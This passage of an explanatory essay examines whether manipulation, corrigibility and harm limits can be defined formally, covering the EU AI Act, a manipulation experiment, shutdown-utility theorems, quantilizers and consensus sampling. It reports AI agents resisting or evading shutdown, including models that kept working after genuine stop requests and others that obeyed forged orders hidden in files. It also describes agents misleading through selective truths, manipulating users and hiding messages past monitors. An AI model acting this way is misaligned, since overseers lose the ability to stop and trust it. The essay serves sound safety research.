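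Words such as "faulty", "weakness" and "mistake" reintroduce value judgements. Whether Tonya's guilt is faulty depends on whether her plan would wrong anybody. Two people could agree on every fact about her psychology and still disagree about that. A mathematical model can identify false beliefs if it includes the truth, but it can identify excessive guilt only if someone has specified how much guilt is appropriate.

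### The argument from context

The case against a context-free definition of manipulation goes like this:

1. Whether an influence is manipulative depends on the influencer's reasons, the roles of the people involved and what the target has consented to.
2. Reasons, roles and consent are not functions of the output or of the changes it causes in belief and choice. They can differ when all of those are the same.
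3. A context-free formal condition considers only the output and those changes, so it must treat such cases alike.
4. Therefore, no context-free formal condition matches the concept of manipulation.

Suppose Ruth, who is 74, is wondering whether to buy a hearing aid. She gets a message that reads, "Your grandchildren won't be small for ever. Get a hearing aid this week." The message raises her confidence that a hearing aid would help her from 50 to 70 per cent, and her chance of buying one this week from 10 to 40 per cent. Assume these effects are the same whoever sends it.

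| Sender | Reason for choosing this message | What Ruth has agreed to | Manipulative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | He has seen her lose track of conversations | She asked him to keep pushing her | Probably not |
| Seller | It sold more hearing aids than any other wording | Nothing | Yes |
| Doctor | Ruth's test shows a loss that a hearing aid would help | Medical advice | Probably not |

The sender's reasons make the clearest difference. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence that aims to be effective but whose method isn't explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the other person. The seller fits this definition because he would have used any wording that sold as well. It also covers cases in which nobody intends a trick, such as when software tests many versions of a message and automatically keeps the most profitable one. If the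 seller had instead examined Ruth's hearing and wanted her to know what she was missing, the accusation would be much weaker, although she would have read the same words. (Klenk's criterion may be too broad, since people also dress up for a date because it works.)

The doctor's role matters because Ruth expects a doctor's advice to rest on an examination. If the doctor sent the message to every patient over 70 without testing anyone, she would be exploiting that expectation. Ruth doesn't expect this of an advertisement. A patient may also find a doctor harder to refuse than a friend.

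The role of consent is more open to dispute. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence and meaningfully assent to it are persuaded, not manipulated. But one could say that Ruth's friend manipulates her with her permission, much as a magician misdirects a willing audience. Consent would then make the influence acceptable, but it would still be manipulation. This objection doesn't defeat the argument, which needs only one of the three factors to matter, and the seller's reasons seem to matter.

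The claim that outputs don't determine reasons is true of a single message but less convincing for a sender's behaviour as a whole. If Ruth's hearing were perfect and the senders knew it, her friend and her doctor would not send the message, but the seller still would. An auditor who could run a chatbot on both versions of Ruth would learn something about why it sends the message. Comparing two runs in this way also reveals whether a computer leaks secrets.

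Roles and consent don't appear in the outputs, but a specification can include them as inputs. For example, it could record that Ruth asked her friend to keep pushing her. Someone would still have to decide whether her request covered remarks about her grandchildren. The argument therefore rules out any test that looks only at a message and its effects, but not a formal definition that includes a model of the relationship. Building that model would take many of the judgements that a formal definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

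### Why measurement also needs context

Klenk applies the point to software that searches text for signs of manipulation. The sentence "you promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation. No fixed list of words or patterns can separate the two, so a classifier would need information about the speaker's motives or how the message came about.

Incentives are probably the easiest of Carroll and colleagues' four ingredients to study, because developers know what they reward. But an incentive isn't proof of manipulation, as the system that picks maths exercises showed.

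On one account, a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. Researchers don't agree on how to test this. One proposal requires, among other things, that the system foresee the result of its action, which is hard to establish for a language model because its representation of the world is hidden in its weights. But if the definition leaves out intent, a system that tries random actions during training and stumbles once on something hidden, harmful and rewarded would count as manipulative, even if it never did it again.

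A definition that requires manipulation to be covert must specify what the person is unaware of. Ruth may know that she is reading an advertisement but not that software chose its wording, or that it did so by testing thousands of alternatives. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any threshold for covertness would suit every context. Asking people whether a system influenced them is unreliable because the question may encourage them to say yes.

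They also suggest that influence people know about but don't agree to is coercion, not manipulation. This conflicts with the encyclopedia, which treats nagging and guilt trips as manipulation even though people usually notice them and can refuse. A test that requires manipulation to be covert would therefore miss some of its most familiar forms.

Harm clearly depends on values. If a recommender makes its users more left-wing or more right-wing, people will disagree about whether it has harmed those users. Manipulation can also occur without harm. Even if the hearing aid turned out to be the best purchase Ruth ever made, the seller would still have manipulated her.

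### Settling for part of the concept

A technical definition can cover just a part of the ordinary concept that matters and that people can check. If the seller writes "only three left" when he has 300 in stock, he breaks a rule against false claims of scarcity, and enforcing that rule requires only the stock records. Similarly, according to the encyclopedia, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but he thinks an approximate one is good enough for a legal right against certain forms of manipulation.

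Another option is to join several partial tests with "or". Klenk describes how Kenton and colleagues did this, counting influence as manipulation if it bypasses people's reason, tricks them or pressures them. A combined test misses fewer cases, but it also produces every false alarm that the separate tests produce. If three tests each wrongly flag a different 5 per cent of harmless messages, the combined test wrongly flags 15 per cent. Kenton and colleagues accept that their definition may be too broad, and it might even include a story that plays on its readers' emotions.

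Klenk also objects on practical grounds that a label saying "this message is designed to influence you" may help against hidden influence but does nothing about pressure, so developers need to know which kind of manipulation they are dealing with. That seems a reason to name and test each kind separately rather than give up on partial definitions. A greater worry is that a system trained to avoid the listed techniques but still rewarded for sales could learn unlisted ones.

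Lawyers have long worked with partial definitions that vary by field. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) gives the examples of tricking a patient into a procedure, deceiving voters and getting someone to buy a stock at an artificially inflated price. Even within finance, the rules differ between countries. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in Britain.

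### The European ban

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some manipulative AI systems. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, quote the version that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. The final text keeps its four main conditions in similar words:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
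2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm or is likely to.

Checking each condition requires information about the situation. We need a baseline to decide what Ruth would otherwise have done. If the hearing aid works and she can easily afford it, she suffers no significant harm, so the ban doesn't apply even though the seller manipulated her. If the same message leads her to spend her rent money on a hearing aid she doesn't need, the ban might apply.

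Franklin and colleagues criticize the draft for leaving its key terms undefined, and they offer definitions. They define an informed decision as one that requires comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI system's influence and the absence of manipulation. The last requirement makes the definition circular when applied to this ban. A court would establish unlawful manipulation partly by finding that a person couldn't make an informed decision, but it would first have to know whether the person had been manipulated.

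The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the prohibited practices exclude lawful persuasion, which they associate with transparency and respect for people's autonomy. A company therefore still has to judge whether its system's influence counts as lawful persuasion. The 2023 draft also exempted approved therapy from the ban on subliminal techniques if the person had given specific informed consent, so whether a technique was legal could depend on its purpose and the person's consent.

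Krook doubts that the Act will prevent harm that builds up over months of conversation with a chatbot. A bot that keeps reinforcing a user's low mood may never send a single message that looks dangerous. Krook also cites evidence that telling users they are talking to a machine can increase their trust in it, so such labels may not help either.

### Measuring manipulation in an experiment

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, look for harm both in how a system influences people and in what happens to those people. The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro (2025) in nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India.

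Participants first rated their opinion from 0 to 100, such as their support for a policy or their preference between two food supplements. In the finance studies, they instead divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. About a third of all participants then read cards that favoured one side. The others had a conversation of at least five exchanges with the model, whose hidden goal was to move them towards one side. One version of the model's instructions required it to use specific manipulative techniques. The other didn't mention such techniques and prohibited it from deceiving the participant or inventing misinformation.

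Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. The petitions, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of replies when the first model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent even when it wasn't.

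More cues didn't reliably bring more influence. On public policy, both versions of the model changed beliefs more than the cards did, but the difference between the two versions wasn't statistically significant. On finance, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening beliefs people already held, but not at reversing them. On health, the version not told to manipulate strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have been unusually persuasive because they looked like reviews from a focus group.

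Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to show less change in belief, while those in which the model maligned other groups tended to show more. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons. Results also differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States. A score from one country or subject is therefore a poor guide to the score in another.

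The study leaves out some of the hardest questions by design. The researchers knew that the model had a hidden goal because they had given it one, whereas an auditor of a commercial chatbot would have to find out whether it had one. The researchers call their measure of changed beliefs "persuasive efficacy" because it includes people the model convinced with good arguments. The measure also doesn't show whether anyone ended up worse off.

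Counting cues also requires context. The researchers validated their automated judge only on conversations about public policy, and some of the cues depend on facts outside the text. The message to Ruth urges her to act this week, and whether that urgency is false depends on how fast her hearing is getting worse.

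## Can corrigibility be proved of an agent?

Whether an influence counts as manipulation depends on reasons, roles and consent. Corrigibility looks easier to define, because anyone can see whether somebody pressed a stop button and whether the machine stopped. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, looked for a utility function (a formula that scores outcomes) that would make an agent with a shutdown button behave well. An agent that maximizes its expected score should:

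1. shut down when someone presses the button,
2. have no incentive to prevent the press,
3. have no incentive to cause the press,
4. create other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too, and
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal.

They found no function that met all five criteria. To see why, suppose the painter from earlier is a robot that scores 10 points for finishing a kitchen and c points for shutting down when the owner presses stop. Normally she presses it with probability 0.4. The robot can lower that probability to 0.1 by locking the door, or raise it to 0.9 by choosing an ugly colour. Either action takes 1 point off its score for finishing.

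| Robot's choice | Expected score | c = 0 | c = 10 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint normally | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4c | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Lock the door | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c | 8.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Choose an ugly colour | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c | 0.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

If c is below 7, the robot locks the door. If c is above 10.2, it tries to get the owner to stop it. The safe range shrinks as the robot loses fewer points for taking these actions. If each action lost it 0.1 points, c would have to be between 9.7 and 10.02. Soares and colleagues prove that a reward for shutdown that is too low or too high always creates such incentives.

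Setting c to 10, the value of finishing, works in this example. But if the robot learns that a finished kitchen will bring an order for the whole house, finishing becomes worth more than 10, and the robot again has a reason to lock the door.

### Compensation for shutting down

Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference, which LessWrong's entry *utility indifference* describes as the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem, adjusts the compensation as prospects change. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, an agent that has taken action a and then sees the button pressed gets its shutdown score plus

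f(a) = E[normal score | no press, a] − E[shutdown score | press, a].

On average, the robot then gets the same value whether or not the owner presses the button. Either way, painting normally is worth 10 and painting behind a locked door is worth 9, so the robot leaves the door open. It also shuts down when the owner presses the button.

But the robot no longer has an incentive to make sure its helpers shut down. Suppose it builds a helper, and including a working stop function would lose the robot 0.01 points. The robot will leave the function out, however heavily the shutdown score penalizes a helper that keeps going, because f(a) compensates the robot for the penalty.

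The robot also has a reason to press its own button after bad news. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5. Suppose it builds an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the average score without a press is 10, and the compensation makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent builds the arm because doing so raises its expected score from 5 to 10.

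*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a repair called causal indifference. It scores the agent in two imagined cases, one where somebody sets the button to "pressed" by hand and one where somebody sets it to "not pressed". Setting the button by hand doesn't affect the coin, so the agent gains nothing from the arm. The agent also prepares for the "pressed" case, so it builds helpers that can stop. However, it still has no reason to tell the owner what she needs to know to press the button at the right time.

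Laurent Orseau and Armstrong extended indifference to agents that learn over many steps. Their "safe interruptibility" (2016) aims to keep interruptions from teaching an agent to avoid interruption. It doesn't ensure that the agent is honest or that any agents it creates are obedient. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a way to convert any goal into one that meets every criterion except the fourth, and an extension to address the fourth.

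### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt start from what the human needs and not from the agent's incentives. In their model, the agent acts, the human decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent decides whether to comply. The outcome has some utility for the human, with 0 as a neutral level. They define three conditions:

- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the agent and any agents it has created shut down with probability 1.
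- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, letting the agent continue has a lower expected utility than shutdown.
- Caution: shutting the agent down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least 0.

An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent gives the human an expected utility of at least 0, the neutral level. A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, and an obedient agent complies. In all other cases, the expected result is at least as good as shutdown. The human's overall expected utility is therefore at least that of shutdown, which caution keeps at 0 or above.

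Suppose painting goes well in 70 per cent of kitchens, where it is worth 5 to the owner. In the others, fumes build up and letting the robot continue is worth −20 to her. Shutdown is worth 0 unless the table gives another value.

| Situation | What the owner does | Her expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| The robot shows her the fume level | Stops it when there are fumes | 3.5 |
| She can't find out about the fumes | Always stops it, if she is vigilant | 0 |
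| The robot convinces her that fumes are harmless | Never stops it, so she isn't vigilant | −2.5 |
| Stopping would leave a gas pipe open, which costs her 30 | Never stops it, though she is vigilant | −2.5 |

The last row shows why the definition includes caution. Without it, a robot could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

These conditions prevent the agent from using threats, lies or silence to avoid a shutdown that the human needs, but they allow other kinds of manipulation. The robot could flatter the owner into having the whole house painted, as long as letting the robot continue is still better for her than stopping it. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. An agent may even manipulate someone into being vigilant if its other work makes up for the harm.

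### Changing one's mind

An agent can benefit someone without leaving her in control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, works out what she really wants, and disobeys her, so she gets the right result. But if her values changed so that she mainly wanted the chatbot to obey her, she would get a utility of −1, whereas shutdown would give her 0.

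Alexander Turner proposed testing for control by asking what would happen if the human wanted something else. Carey and Everitt call an agent non-obstructive for a set of changes to the human's values and behaviour if, under each change, she does at least as well as she would with shutdown. They prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive for all changes that leave her vigilant. The result doesn't require caution, because non-obstruction compares her outcome with shutdown rather than with zero utility.

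They also give an algorithm that produces shutdown instructable agents whenever such agents are possible, by maximizing any goal subject to the three conditions. But vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility function, and a developer who could write that down would have much less need for a shutdown button. Defining when the human ought to press the button therefore requires the value judgements that the button seemed to avoid.

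### Five ranked goals

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to avoid needing the human's utility function by rewarding safe behaviour directly. In a one-round game, the agent sends a message and then either waits for the human to approve an action, disables its off switch and acts, or turns itself off. If it waits, the human replies "on" or "off". The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five terms. The weights in this table are an example.

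| Term | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or turning itself off | w₁ = 10 |
| Switch access | 0, minus any change in the predicted chance that the switch works | w₂ = 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every sentence is true, otherwise −1 | w₃ = 6 |
| Low impact | 0, minus the average change in how achievable a set of other goals is | w₄ = 5 |
| Task | Between −B and B (here B = 1) | w₅ = 1 |

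The weights must decrease from top to bottom, with large enough gaps:

w₁ > w₃ + w₄/2 + B·w₅

w₃ > w₄/2 + B·w₅

w₄ > 2B·w₅/c

Here c is the size of the smallest possible impact penalty above zero. The example weights meet all three conditions if c is 0.5.

Nayebi's one-step theorem states that the best policy is then to wait, leave the switch alone, tell no lies, have minimal impact and, within those limits, pursue the task. The proof compares the worst case for waiting with the best case for not waiting. An agent that waits scores at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2. An agent that acts without approval or turns itself off scores at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3. Waiting therefore scores at least 1 point more. By the same method, replacing a lie with a true sentence gains at least 5 points, and avoiding unnecessary impact gains at least 0.5.

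The rules of the game assume part of the result. If the agent waits and the human replies "off", the agent is off by definition. The theorem shows that the agent will give her the choice, but not that a real machine would respect her answer.

Giving the human the choice may not be enough to protect her. In another of Nayebi's examples, an action is worth −2 to the human and shutdown is worth −1, but she approves everything. The agent waits, tells the truth and gets her approval, and she ends up with −2. To prove that the agent benefits her, Nayebi has to add Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution as assumptions.

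### When the scores are slightly wrong

A real agent would have to learn the five terms and plan imperfectly. Suppose its learned total score is never off by more than m, and its policy falls short of the best one by at most p. Nayebi proves that

Pr[the agent acts without approval, turns itself off, lies or has avoidable impact] ≤ C · (p + 4m),

where C is the sum of the reciprocals of the three winning margins. In the example, C = 1/1 + 1/5 + 1/0.5 = 3.2. If m and p are both 0.01, the probability of failure is at most 16 per cent. That is a weak guarantee for a demanding level of accuracy, since the total score can range from −29 to 17. The abstract speaks of mean-squared error, but the theorem limits the largest error in any situation. A learned score that is excellent on average and badly wrong in one unusual situation doesn't qualify.

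So Nayebi has proved a conditional, numerical guarantee within a given model. The learned scores must be accurate everywhere, and the human must be vigilant for the agent to benefit her. Differential privacy also gives a numerical guarantee, but its proof assumes nothing about the data or the competence of the people it protects.

### True sentences and loopholes

The truthfulness term checks only whether each sentence is true, so both statements about the used car's tyres would pass. In the 2026 version, Nayebi replies that the low-impact term blocks true but misleading statements that lead towards irreversible outcomes. Whether it does depends on which other goals the designer includes in the term, and the reply doesn't cover misleading statements whose effects can be reversed.

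The agent even has a reason to make such statements. Once the top four terms are satisfied, it chooses the true, minimal-impact message that maximizes its expected task score, given how the human will respond. Suppose the action scores 1 and shutdown scores 0, and the human approves the action 20 per cent of the time if the agent mentions a side effect but 90 per cent of the time if it mentions only the benefits. The agent will then mention only the benefits.

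Soares and colleagues had objected to explicit penalties for deception ten years earlier, because an agent that would gain by misleading its programmers will look for ways to do it that the penalty doesn't cover. They compared this to adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil in a toaster that burns bread. They wanted an agent that never has an incentive to deceive. Nayebi's weights ensure that the agent loses by committing the listed violations, but it still benefits from any influence that the terms don't measure.

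### Many rounds and new agents

Nayebi extends the game to T rounds and lets the agent create other agents. The model defines creation so that every new agent inherits the same five terms. The fourth criterion of Soares and colleagues therefore holds by assumption.

With several rounds, an unsafe move could bring more reward later. The proof works only if the immediate advantage of a safe move outweighs everything the agent might gain afterwards. That requires a small discount factor γ, the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. Nayebi puts the limit at 1/3 in the best case, but raising the fourth weight means raising the three above it too, which forces γ below 1/9. The theorem therefore covers only agents that heavily discount rewards in the next round. Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards of more far-sighted agents, although clipping also limits how much better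 a safe move can score than an unsafe one.

The limit on the probability of failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. Its multiplier is 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. At γ = 1/20, the multiplier for five rounds is 168,421.

Two further results in the theorem guarantee very little. The first concerns a measure of human control that runs from 0 (full control) to 1 (none). Even if the agent never fails, the theorem guarantees only that the probability of this measure rising above 0.9 within 100 rounds is at most 99.6 per cent. The second result is that the human benefits if the expected task score in every safe round is at least B. Since B is also the highest possible score, every safe round would have to be perfect, and even then the formula allows no error.

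### Checking a modified agent

Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. Such a program would be useful because an attacker might overwrite the five terms. If it existed, it could also determine whether any computer program P ever finishes. We could build an agent that runs P, does nothing else while P is running, and disables its off switch if P finishes, then check whether that agent ever violates corrigibility. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine whether every P finishes.

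This doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular agent is corrigible. The same argument applies to privacy, using a program that publishes Alice's record if P finishes. Differential privacy is still useful because engineers design programs to be provably private instead of having to judge arbitrary ones. They can't rely on that design once an attacker has rewritten the agent.

The question becomes decidable if it covers only a fixed number of steps. In principle, a checker could go through every possible run of that length, but there may be far too many to check in practice. Nayebi proposes running the agent repeatedly in a simulator and estimating how often it violates corrigibility. Adding random noise to the results makes the check differentially private, so it reveals little about the agent beyond the verdict.

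Nayebi defines a safe agent as one whose probability of a violation within those steps is zero, but any agent passes the test if its estimated probability is below one in four. An agent that disables its switch in one run out of ten would usually pass. A stricter test could require a long series of runs without a violation. After 3,000 such runs, all independent, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about one in a thousand, though only for situations like those in the simulator.

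### No preference about how long to run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley tries to remove an agent's incentive to interfere with its shutdown button. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes one of Thornley's theorems about agents that can influence whether the button is pressed. Under six conditions, an agent will prevent the press if it prefers the outcome it expects without one, and will cause the press if it prefers the outcome it expects with one. One condition is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the effects of tampering.

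Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Unlike an indifferent agent, it doesn't start to prefer a longer trajectory when someone adds a small reward to that trajectory. Suppose the painting robot scores 4 if the owner stops it halfway and 10 if it finishes, and locking the door lowers its score by 1 in either case. Locking is worse at each length, so a robot that compares only trajectories of equal length has no reason to lock the door.

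Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave like this in small grid worlds, where they collected coins and could press a button that made the game last longer. A "neutrality" score was highest when an agent chose each available length equally often. A "usefulness" score compared the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

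Thorstad objects that an agent can meet this definition of usefulness and still forgo large gains. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long one offers ten. An ordinary agent extends the game and collects ten. A neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 5.5, yet both count as fully useful. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, ignoring the effect of his choice on whether he goes to jail. But the robot leaves the door unlocked because it ignores how its actions affect how long it runs, so some of this loss seems unavoidable.

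Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, give up the third criterion instead. They propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down, so that a shutdown can warn developers of dangerous abilities. They also argue that they can keep such agents from manipulating people into shutting them down. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) sketches a safety theorem for an agent inside two nested sandboxes that can reach its shutdown button by breaking out of the inner one. The theorem assumes that the agent will be able to break out of the inner sandbox before it becomes dangerous, and will then press the button at once. It also requires that people not push ahead after the shutdown.

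### Would an ordinary agent resist?

Thorstad also questions how researchers pose the problem. If the worry is human extinction, what matters is whether agents resist shutdown when their actions would cause a catastrophe and someone has asked them to stop. Thorstad drops the demand that an agent never encourage its own shutdown, because encouraging it could be the right thing to do in such a case. (The warning about chlorine at the water plant is an example.)

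On this view, Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who wants to eat something disgusting he has found on a walk but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down gives an agent evidence that continuing may be disastrous, and the agent may also care about respecting the request.

Thorstad makes a different objection to a theorem that Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar proved in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). The theorem concerns an agent in a situation unlike any in its training. The agent would collect the reward for shutdown only once, but it could return to other states and collect their rewards repeatedly. If the agent is patient enough, swapping the rewards of shutdown and any of these states turns a reward function that favours shutdown into one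 that favours staying on. With nine such states, at most one in ten reward functions favours shutdown. But we can infer from this how likely an agent is to resist shutdown only if training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. Thorstad objects that trained models generalize, so a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake either.

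These are good objections to treating the theorems as predictions, but they don't guarantee corrigibility. An agent that stops because it takes a request as evidence that it should stop may carry on if it thinks the human is mistaken. A stop button would be especially useful when the human is not fully rational or the agent's initial assumptions are wrong, but Carey and Everitt note that agents designed to learn and serve human preferences can ignore instructions in those cases.

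Current models usually comply with shutdown requests in tests, but not always. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded coding sessions and gave seven models a way to check whether a request came from a trusted operator. Thornley co-wrote the paper, but the models were not trained by his method. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate for a single model, 11.7 per cent on one set. Some models kept working even after confirming that the request was genuine, and a common explanation was that the task came first.

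Without the means to check, Qwen's rate on the same tasks rose to 47.5 per cent, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0 to 23 per cent. But obeying every request isn't safe either. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown orders in files the models read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Fable 5 stopped in one. Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience treats the human's request as a single variable, so a developer applying it has to make sure the agent can tell a real request from a forged one.

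## Can harm be bounded without first defining it?

Nayebi's five terms and lists of manipulative techniques both miss any harm that nobody thought to include. Another kind of guarantee needs no list. It starts from a reference system that people already trust and requires that, for every set U of possible outputs,

Pr[the system's output is in U] ≤ R · Pr[the reference's output is in U].

U can be the set of answers that contain a lie, or that omit a drug's side effects, or that do some harm nobody has thought of yet. As with differential privacy, the inequality holds for all these sets at once.

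With e^ε in place of R, the two inequalities are nearly the same. Near access-freeness also has this form, with the safe model as the reference. But differential privacy limits how far an output's probability can rise or fall, whereas the bound here limits only how far it can rise. Differential privacy also compares a program with itself on neighbouring datasets, neither of which has to be good, while the guarantee here is worthless if the reference is harmful.

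### Choosing from the best one per cent

Suppose a charity wants an AI system to write fundraising letters. The reference is the range of letters the charity's experienced staff would write, and one in a million of those contains an invented story about a sick child. A system that searches for the letter with the highest predicted donations may well pick one with an invented story.

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a safer design called a "quantilizer". It ranks the reference's possible actions by predicted success and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top million of 100 million letters. Only 100 of the 100 million contain an invented story, so even if all of them are in the top million, the chance of picking one is 1 in 10,000.

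A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference, so R = 1/q. Expected harm of any kind rises by at most that factor. MIRI notes that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm achieves a higher predicted score.

The limit is useful only for harms that the reference model rarely causes. When Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, 8.8 per cent of its replies contained a manipulative cue even when it was not instructed to manipulate. With that model as the reference and q = 0.01, the bound would be 880 per cent, which rules out nothing.

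The bound also doesn't depend on why a system chooses its actions. The quantilizer picks letters for the money they are expected to raise rather than the reasons they reveal, so it could count as manipulative under Klenk's definition even if the staff would have written each letter for good reasons.

The donation forecasts may also ignore some effects of the letters. Suppose half of the staff's letters create goodwill worth €10 and the other half cause annoyance that costs €10. These effects cancel out on average, but if the annoying letters raise the most money, the top 1 per cent may all be annoying. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that without a limit on how good or bad such hidden effects can be, only exact imitation of the reference keeps any guarantee of overall performance.

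Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In one, a pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The quantilizers outperformed ordinary optimizers on all three tasks. They did clearly better than simple imitation with a hopping robot, but somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one of the three to which the theoretical guarantee applied.

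*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares a quantilizer to someone who picks at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, and raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from. One possible source is a model trained on human behaviour, from which a developer could draw many outputs and keep the best. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that drawing more samples makes such a system more dangerous as well as more powerful. Sampling is also slow, since reaching the best thousandth takes about 1,000 draws. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting optimization in this way is unlikely to be worth the loss in performance, which affects everything the system does.

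### Trusting several models without knowing which

Consensus sampling, the method of Kalai and colleagues, doesn't require anyone to identify a trustworthy model. It takes k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe. The algorithm works like this:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Compute the probability of that answer under each of the k models.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
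4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

Suppose two of three models are safe. If the models give an ordinary answer probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the algorithm accepts it with probability 0.025/0.03, or about 83 per cent. If the third model has hidden a message in an answer, the probabilities might be 10^−9, 10^−9 and 0.3. The algorithm then accepts it about once in 100 million times.

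Kalai and colleagues prove that, for every set of outputs, the algorithm's risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In any one round, the chance of drawing a given answer is the average of its probabilities under all k models. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance gives the average of the s smallest probabilities, which can't exceed the average for the s safest models. Over R rounds, the total risk is at most R times the bound for one round. The proof assumes nothing about the other models, which may be working together to cause harm.

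This makes the method suitable for harms that nobody can see, such as a credit card number that a model has hidden in a picture so well that no inspection would reveal it. Kalai and colleagues prove that the unsafe models can add at most log₂(R + 1) bits of hidden information to an answer, or 4 bits if R is 15. The bound holds because the algorithm behaves as if it drew R answers from the safe models and let the unsafe ones choose which to release, or none, which gives them R + 1 options.

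### When the models disagree

The safe models must also resemble each other, or the algorithm will keep abstaining. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never give the same answer. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9^R. That bound is 35 per cent for R = 10 and first falls below 1 per cent at R = 44. No other method can achieve a lower worst-case risk without abstaining more often.

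Long answers make this much harder. Suppose two safe models often choose between two equally good phrasings, and one picks the first 60 per cent of the time while the other picks it 40 per cent of the time. Their overlap is 0.8 for one choice but about 0.04 for 100 choices. Guaranteeing an abstention rate below 1 per cent would then require an R of more than 200. Kalai and colleagues suggest training models to stay close to a common standard, or using the method for short answers such as yes or no.

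Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a made-up 20-digit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would release such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never released one, and its abstention rate fell from 37 per cent at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. This was an easy case, as they acknowledge, because the two safe sources were the same model and the unsafe one gave its own picture a probability of 1.

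*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticizes the frequent abstentions and proposes a variant that always answers. If the algorithm rejects every candidate, the variant releases one of the rejected answers. Its risk is at most

R · (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R · (risk of the released rejects),

where Z is the chance of acceptance in one round. The paper treats the second term as negligible, but that depends on the overlap. If Z is 0.02 and R is 10, about 82 per cent of requests end with a rejected answer, and nothing in the proof limits how risky those answers are. Abstaining seems the better choice when the models disagree that much.

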